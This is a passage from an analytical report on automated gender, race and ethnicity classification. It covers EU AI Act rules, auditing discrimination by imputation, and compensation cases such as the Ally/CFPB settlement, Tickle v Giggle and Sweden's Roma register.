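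Gender is in neither group. The high-risk category covers the sensitive traits listed in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which do not include gender. Under the draft guidelines, a shop that guesses customers' gender from how they type in order to personalise advertisements therefore does not have to follow the high-risk rules. Cameras at the EU's borders that guess travellers' age and gender would not count as high-risk biometric systems either, although they might fall under separate rules if officials used the results to judge how risky a traveller is. This follows the wording of the law but does not account for the trouble that a gender label can cause at a border when it contradicts a passport.

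Those who use biometric categorisation must at least tell people that it is operating, a duty that took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. They do not have to explain its purpose, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Sami might therefore see a notice about the cameras without learning that they are used to guess gender, and the notice would not include the label he got.

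The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. For stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This table leaves out the exceptions, and other laws, such as the GDPR, may forbid something that the AI Act allows:

| Trait guessed from biometric data | AI Act rules in December 2026 | Change in December 2027 |
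|---|---|---|
| Race | Banned | None |
| Religion | Banned | None |
| Ethnic origin | Allowed, with notice | High-risk rules begin |
| Gender | Allowed, with notice | None |

### Withdrawals and a court ruling

Some companies have stopped offering gender labels without waiting for a ban. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-analysis service would no longer tag people as "man" or "woman", because appearance does not reveal gender. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender, age and emotion detection from its face-analysis service. It made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind users.

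These withdrawals now have less effect than they would have had in 2020, because developers can get gender labels from a general model instead.

Courts can stop particular installations. In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, put screens and cameras on some platform doors. The cameras estimated the gender, age and emotions of passengers looking at advertisements. A consumer group, Idec, sued, and in 2021 a court ruled against the company for doing this without passengers' consent. ViaQuatro had argued that the system did not identify anyone, but passengers could not easily avoid the doors. The ruling was based on consent and consumer rights, so it did not depend on how often the labels were wrong.

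### Why some guessing may be needed

Banning every guess would also stop investigators from using guesses to find discrimination. If a bank has no record of its customers' race, nobody can tell from its files whether it charges Black customers more. Dong and Wang recall that the CFPB, a regulator, used imputed race to look for disparities in car loans, and that critics attacked its method as statistically invalid. Some of these critics wanted to limit the agency's powers. Dong and Wang therefore warn that claiming imputation is always invalid can help those who discriminate.

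The AI Act's new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The article does not legalize selling or using a system that the Act bans.

In discussing US constitutional law, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes investigating a disparity from deciding who gets a benefit. Quaresmini and Zanotti's ban on using labels to control access has a similar effect. A wrong label in an audit may distort the result, but nobody loses a job because of it.

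Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the apparent race of people in AI-generated pictures. They prompted three image generators to depict people with particular jobs, home towns or surnames, and compared the results with census figures. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented people labelled white more than the other two did. The people in the pictures do not exist, so Gemini could not mislabel anyone real. But census respondents choose their own race, while Gemini's labels are based on appearance. If Gemini tends to label people as white who would call themselves Hispanic, some of the apparent bias comes from its labelling. This matters less when comparing the three generators, as long as Gemini makes similar mistakes with each.

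### Dong and Wang's argument

Dong and Wang give three reasons why every gender guess is to some degree illegitimate. A guess overrides people's authority over their own gender, even when it is right. It reinforces the idea that a certain face or name belongs to a certain gender. And it relies on a list of categories that leaves some people out.

They would still allow some guesses to counter discrimination if there is no reasonable alternative, but only as far as that purpose requires.

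They then distinguish two kinds of sexism, using terms from the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity. Oppositional sexism punishes people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. Traditional sexism often depends on perceived gender. For example, a man who harasses women in the street may also harass a non-binary person whom he takes for a woman. Imputation can therefore validly measure how people treat those they see as women, even though it cannot establish who is a woman.

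An invented example shows what imputation can and cannot detect. An employer interviews 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. A program guesses their gender from their names and is wrong for a random 10% of each group. It labels 90 women and 10 men as women, of whom 27 and 5 get interviews, and makes the opposite mistake with the others:

| | Applicants | Interviewed |
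|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 100 | 32 |
| Labelled as men | 100 | 48 |

The measured gap of 16 points is smaller than the true gap but still clear evidence of a disparity. Suppose that 10 non-binary people also apply and the employer rejects them all because they are non-binary. The program labels five as women and five as men. The interview rates fall to 30.5% and 45.7%, and the gap is still about 15 points. These figures don't show that the employer rejected every non-binary applicant.

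### How well the premises hold up

The claim that every guess is illegitimate covers very different cases. A program that bars a trans woman from an app clearly restricts her. An analyst who guesses the gender of 10,000 applicants, publishes one percentage and deletes the labels restricts them much less, if at all. Dong and Wang reply that even this makes guessing seem normal. That may be true, but it is a claim about the practice's long-term effects, which they do not measure. Their phrase "to some degree" therefore matters, because whether an audit is worth doing depends on the degree.

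Their case for validity depends on the program classifying people as the discriminating person does. If a program classifies a woman called Alex as a man, it correctly reflects the view of a recruiter who makes the same mistake. But the program may have been trained on baby-name records, while the recruiter also noticed her hobbies and her old school. Dong and Wang recommend asking recruiters to label real CVs and training the program on those labels.

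They apply a similar test to studies of film that use software to measure how long men and women appear on screen. Most of this software analyzes only faces, while audiences also hear voices and notice how characters address each other. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and looking up their biographies or their characters' descriptions would probably work better. This avoids guessing gender but requires face recognition, which has its own privacy problems.

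In their summary, Dong and Wang say that imputation "fundamentally cannot capture" harms to trans and non-binary people, but this is stronger than their full argument. They accept elsewhere that software could detect people whose appearance departs from gender norms, and so measure some discrimination against them. This measure would include some men in make-up who are not trans, and miss trans people whom strangers do not recognize as trans. A hostile government could also use the software to find gender-nonconforming people.

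The condition that no reasonable alternative exists may be the hardest to meet. An investigator who asks a sample of people their gender to check the program could measure the gap from their answers alone, though less precisely. If the employer had 10,000 applicants, half of them women, and a random 500 answered, the estimate of a 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Using the program's labels for all 10,000 would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but the estimate would center on 16 points instead of the correct 20.

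Using the labels and the 500 answers together is better than using either alone. The answers would show that the labels are wrong about 10% of the time, and the analyst could then correct the estimate from 16 points back to about 20. They could also show how the employer treats non-binary applicants, which the labels cannot, although 500 people may include too few non-binary applicants to be sure.

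## Compensation when a classification has caused loss

When an audit shows that a lender charged Black customers more, someone still has to decide whom to repay and how much. Correcting a record does not repay anyone either. If Sami's insurer refused to cover a treatment because his record said "female", changing it to "male" will not refund what he paid.

To get compensation, a claimant generally has to show a wrong, a loss and that the wrong caused the loss. Sami would need to show that the hospital or the insurer broke a legal duty, that he had to pay for the treatment, and that the insurer would have paid if his file had listed him as male. A claim can fail on causation even when the wrong and the loss are obvious. If the policy excluded the treatment for everyone, the false entry did not cause his loss. A candidate whom a Brazilian panel wrongly rejected may have had marks too low for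 a reserved job anyway.

### Repaying borrowers whose race nobody had recorded

In December 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million to settle claims by the CFPB and the US Department of Justice (DOJ) that minority borrowers had paid too much for their loans. Borrowers were to get $80 million of this, and the rest was a penalty. Ally did not admit the allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

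Ally bought loan contracts from car dealers, who could charge customers a higher interest rate than Ally's own. The agencies alleged that this markup was, on average, 0.29 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white ones, and 0.20 to 0.22 points higher for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Over the life of a loan, the difference came to between $200 and just over $300.

US rules bar car dealers from collecting their customers' race, so Ally had no record of it. The CFPB used BISG, the formula based on surname and address, and announced that Ally had harmed more than 235,000 minority borrowers. That total was an estimate, and the agency still had to identify the individual borrowers.

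A detailed account of how it did so comes from the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), which quotes CFPB's internal presentations. The report is partisan, written by staff who opposed CFPB's whole campaign against car lenders, and the committee had not officially adopted it.

### Paying by probability or above a cut-off

CFPB staff considered two ways to pay compensation. One was to pay people in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority, so that someone with a 40% probability and a $200 overcharge would get $80. The other was to pay the full overcharge to everyone above a cut-off probability and nothing to anyone below it.

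Suppose 200 borrowers each paid $200 more than the average white borrower. Half of them have an 80% probability of belonging to a minority, and the other half have a 40% probability. If the probabilities are accurate, 120 of the 200 are minority borrowers, who together overpaid by $24,000.

| | Proportional payment | Cut-off of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each borrower with an 80% probability gets | $160 | $200 |
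| Each borrower with a 40% probability gets | $80 | Nothing |
| Minority borrowers get in total | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| White borrowers get in total | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Minority borrowers who get nothing | 0 | 40 |

With these numbers, minority borrowers happen to get the same total under both methods. Proportional payment repays all 120 of them in part, while the cut-off repays 80 in full and leaves 40 with nothing. Proportional payment also gives white borrowers twice as much as the cut-off does, even though its total cost equals the minority borrowers' loss.

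A lower cut-off compensates more minority borrowers but also more white ones. CFPB staff calculated that a cut-off of about 30% to 40% would pay as many people as they had estimated were overcharged. They recognised that a higher cut-off would leave money unspent or give the people above it more than they had lost.

### Opting out, opting in and coming forward

CFPB chose cut-offs, but it asked for more from people whose race was less certain. Its staff first suggested dividing lines at 80% and 40%, and the agency eventually used 95% and 50%. The probability in question was the combined chance of being Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander. To qualify, at least one borrower on the contract had to belong to one of these groups, and the markup had to be above the average for white borrowers. Letters went out from June 2015:

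| Combined probability | What the person had to do | Response by December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Nothing, unless they wanted to opt out | 201,212 letters sent, and 0.46% of recipients opted out |
| 50% to 95% | Opt in by signing and returning a form | 218,457 letters sent, and 47.92% of recipients returned the form |
| Below 50% | Find a form on the settlement website and tick a race | No letters sent, and 94 people claimed |

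DOJ had firmly opposed the opt-out tier because white borrowers would get cheques unless they declined them. It also considered requiring everyone to confirm their eligibility under penalty of perjury. CFPB staff estimated that if everyone had to return a form, with a cut-off of 50%, only 36,000 to 143,000 people would get paid. The opt-out tier remained, a DOJ official co-signed the letters, and nobody had to confirm their eligibility under penalty of perjury.

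In the end, 235,319 accounts qualified, almost exactly the number the CFPB had announced two years earlier. Payments of $100 to $520 each were due in January 2016.

### The dispute over the result

The Republican staff argue that CFPB dropped safeguards against fraud so that the number of recipients would match its announcement. The internal presentations give this some support, since they cite the figure of 235,000 and warn that DOJ's approach would make it harder to use up the fund. But they also give a separate reason, that if people had to opt in, "many victims will not get damages". When committee staff asked why claimants did not face a penalty for perjury, Rebecca Gelfond, a CFPB official, replied that "we are not in a position to question self-identification of race".

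The figures support CFPB's approach to the opt-out tier. If its probabilities were accurate, at most 5% of those letters, about 10,000, went to people outside the eligible groups. Requiring a form would have excluded most of these people, but also any eligible people who did not reply. Even if four in five eligible people had returned the form, about 38,000 would have received nothing.

The fund stayed at $80 million however many people claimed, so money wrongly paid to white borrowers cost Ally nothing extra but left less for everyone else.

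The final count depended on where CFPB had set the cut-offs and on how many people replied, and nobody checked the recipients' race, so Gelfond was wrong to tell the committee staff that it "validated the proxy methodology". The Republican staff also overreach when they contrast nearly 420,000 letters with 235,000 alleged victims, because the consent order counted contracts, many of which had two borrowers, and the letters seem to have gone to individuals. The qualifying accounts had 301,645 borrowers and co-borrowers in total.

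Their criticism of how CFPB defined an overcharge is stronger. A borrower could pay more than the white average because of a poor credit history, or accept a more expensive loan in return for a cheaper car. To show that a dealer had treated a particular customer unfairly, CFPB would have needed to compare that customer with similar ones at the same dealer at around the same time. The settlement did not require borrowers to prove that discrimination had caused their loss, and some probably could not have done so.

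The Republican staff say little about the minority borrowers to whom BISG gave a low probability of belonging to their group, often Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods or women with a white husband's surname. They got no letter unless a co-borrower scored higher, and judging by the 94 claims, hardly any of them seem to have found the website. The list of eligible groups did not include Middle Eastern people, so Sami would not have qualified even if a dealer had charged him more because of his name.

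### Tickle v Giggle

Unlike Ally's borrowers, who did not have to sue or give evidence, Roxanne Tickle, the trans woman whom Giggle blocked, did both, although she had lost interest in the app. She has had surgery, and her updated birth certificate lists her as female, according to the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judgment, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026).

Giggle, the Australian app for women, screened new users' selfies with software from the American company Kairos, which had a claimed accuracy of 94%. The software let Tickle in when she joined in February 2021. Sall Grover, the app's founder, also reviewed the accepted selfies herself and blocked anyone who looked male to her. The trial judge at the Federal Court of Australia found that Grover probably reached Tickle's photograph that September, after a backlog. Tickle sent several polite emails asking for her access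 back but did not get it.

In August 2024 the trial judge awarded Tickle A$10,000 for indirect discrimination, which means applying a condition to everyone that puts one group at a disadvantage. The condition was to look like a woman who is not trans. Tickle's claim of direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, failed because she had not proved that Grover knew she was trans. On the evidence, Grover had taken her for a man.

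Three appeal judges reversed that part of the decision in May 2026. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act protects gender-related appearance as well as identity, and Grover had excluded Tickle because of facial features associated with trans women. It therefore did not matter whether Grover knew Tickle was trans. The judges found that excluding Tickle and refusing to readmit her were each direct discrimination. In other claims over misclassification, a person who sincerely gets someone's gender wrong can no longer rely on that mistake as a complete defence.

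Giggle and Grover argued that Tickle was a man and that they had therefore excluded her because of her sex, not her gender identity. The trial judge had apparently treated her birth certificate as settling whether she was a woman. The appeal judges disagreed with that approach, because a state document cannot control the meaning of a federal law. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "woman", which they thought included a trans woman who had had surgery. They did not decide whether it also includes a trans woman who has not had surgery.

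### What Tickle's loss was worth

The appeal judges doubled Tickle's award to A$20,000, of which A$12,000 was for the discrimination itself. She had asked for at least A$40,000. The trial judge had kept his award low partly because Tickle had found few people to talk to on the app and seemed to be suing on a point of principle. The appeal judges said the reason for an exclusion can hurt someone even if they had little use for the service. Tickle also could not regain access to the app, because Grover had taken it offline in 2022.

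It was harder for Tickle to show how much of her distress came from the discrimination, as she had to do. Strangers had also sent her offensive messages, and her statement did not separate their effects from Grover's. She described taking medication for anxiety but called no medical evidence. The judges accepted that Grover had hurt her but said these gaps made it difficult to assess the damages properly.

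The other A$8,000 was for conduct that made the injury worse. Grover had repeatedly called Tickle a man in court, which she did not need to do to argue her case, and had publicly portrayed Tickle as a predator. The trial judge had excused the misgendering because Grover sincerely believed what she said, but the appeal judges held that sincerity alone did not excuse it.

Giggle and Grover must also pay up to A$100,000 towards Tickle's costs for the appeal and cross-appeal, which is five times her damages. Few people could risk such an expensive case to contest a misclassification.

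The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), in a decision dated September 10. Giggle had relied on a provision that protects measures to achieve equality between men and women. The lower courts had held that the provision is a defence only to claims of sex discrimination, not to claims about gender identity, and the High Court saw no reason to doubt this. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that the courts misread the provision. The appeal judges conceded that Giggle's reading was more natural if the subsection stood alone. The commentary adds that the refusal sets no precedent, so the High Court could still consider the meaning of "sex" in another case.

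A week later, a tribunal in New South Wales awarded a larger sum of A$35,000 to a trans man whose record contained no error. He had applied for a transfer within the state health service, and a routine check required him to disclose his previous names. The person who asked for them knew him and was going to interview him, and he feared the names would reveal that he was trans. The tribunal found indirect discrimination. Law and Religion Australia considers this decision wrong too.

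### Sweden's register of Roma

In September 2013 a Swedish newspaper revealed that police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, kept a database of about 4,700 people, most of them Roma. Many were not suspected of any crime. The police denied choosing people by ethnicity but admitted wrongly including distant relatives of suspects, according to Fox News' *Swedish government ordered to pay damages for Roma register*. That December a prosecutor closed a criminal investigation after concluding that there was no longer any reason to believe the database was an ethnic register, according to The Local's *Prosecutor shuts down probe into Roma register* (2013).

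The Swedish state accepted that the police register of Roma was illegal and paid 5,000 kronor for invasion of privacy to each person who applied. Eight adults and three children then sued for ethnic discrimination. In June 2016 a Stockholm court awarded them 30,000 kronor each, about $3,650 according to The Local's *Sweden to pay damages over Roma register* (2016). The court found that the police had listed them solely because of their ethnicity. The state appealed, arguing that there were other reasons for the register, and lost in April 2017.

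The state then dropped the argument for everyone else too. It accepted that the police had listed all 4,700 people because they were Roma or closely related to Roma, and offered each of them the same sum, according to *Swedish State to Pay Historic Damages to the Roma Community* (2017), a statement by Civil Rights Defenders, which represented the eleven. If everyone claimed, the total would be about 141 million kronor.

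In this case, the police were wrong to list people by ethnicity, whether or not the entries were accurate. A Roma man could not have asked for a correction, because the police had recorded his ethnicity correctly. His Swedish wife might have had a better case for one, but correcting her entry would have left him on an illegal list.

Payment was also much simpler than in the Ally settlement. The register listed the people whom the police had wronged, so nobody had to prove their ethnicity or estimate it from a surname. Because the sum was flat, they also did not have to prove how the listing had harmed them, but someone whom the police had repeatedly stopped received the same amount as someone who had never noticed any effect.

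### Claims under data protection law

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation as well as rectification. There is no known award under it for a wrong gender, ethnicity or religion entry, although courts may have made some that went unreported or little noticed. The closest known case concerns a different kind of false entry.

Someone sent a forged death certificate for Jonathan Ravelin to the Swedish tax agency, which runs the population register, and the agency recorded him as dead. It changed the entry promptly once it learned of the forgery. Ravelin sued the state, and the district court, Stockholms tingsrätt (2025), dismissed his claim.

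The state's legal representative, Justitiekanslern (2026), sets out the district court's reasoning in a pleading for the appeal. The court held that the agency had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule, because the register is meant to reflect people's real circumstances. But Article 82(3) excuses an organisation that proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A criminal had caused that event, and the court thought the agency had taken suitable precautions. Ravelin objects that the agency knew it received forgeries and has produced no evidence that it assessed the risk. The state replies that forgeries are rare. In 2023 the agency handled about 107,000 death certificates and identified two as probable forgeries.

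The state also denies any breach. It argues that the entry was accurate because it matched the certificate, much as Hungary's supreme court treated "male" as accurate because it matched the birth register. If the appeal court agrees, claimants will find it harder to prove even the first element, the wrong, when an office has correctly copied someone else's mistake. The appeal was still pending in March 2026.

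Under European law, Sami would be better placed than Ravelin in one respect, because the hospital's own clerk guessed his religion and recorded his gender, so the hospital could not blame a forger. His insurer, which only imported the entry, might argue, as the state did, that a duty of accuracy cannot extend beyond what an organisation "could and should know". Once the insurer had received a dated letter saying the entry was wrong, it would find that argument much harder to sustain for any later refusal.
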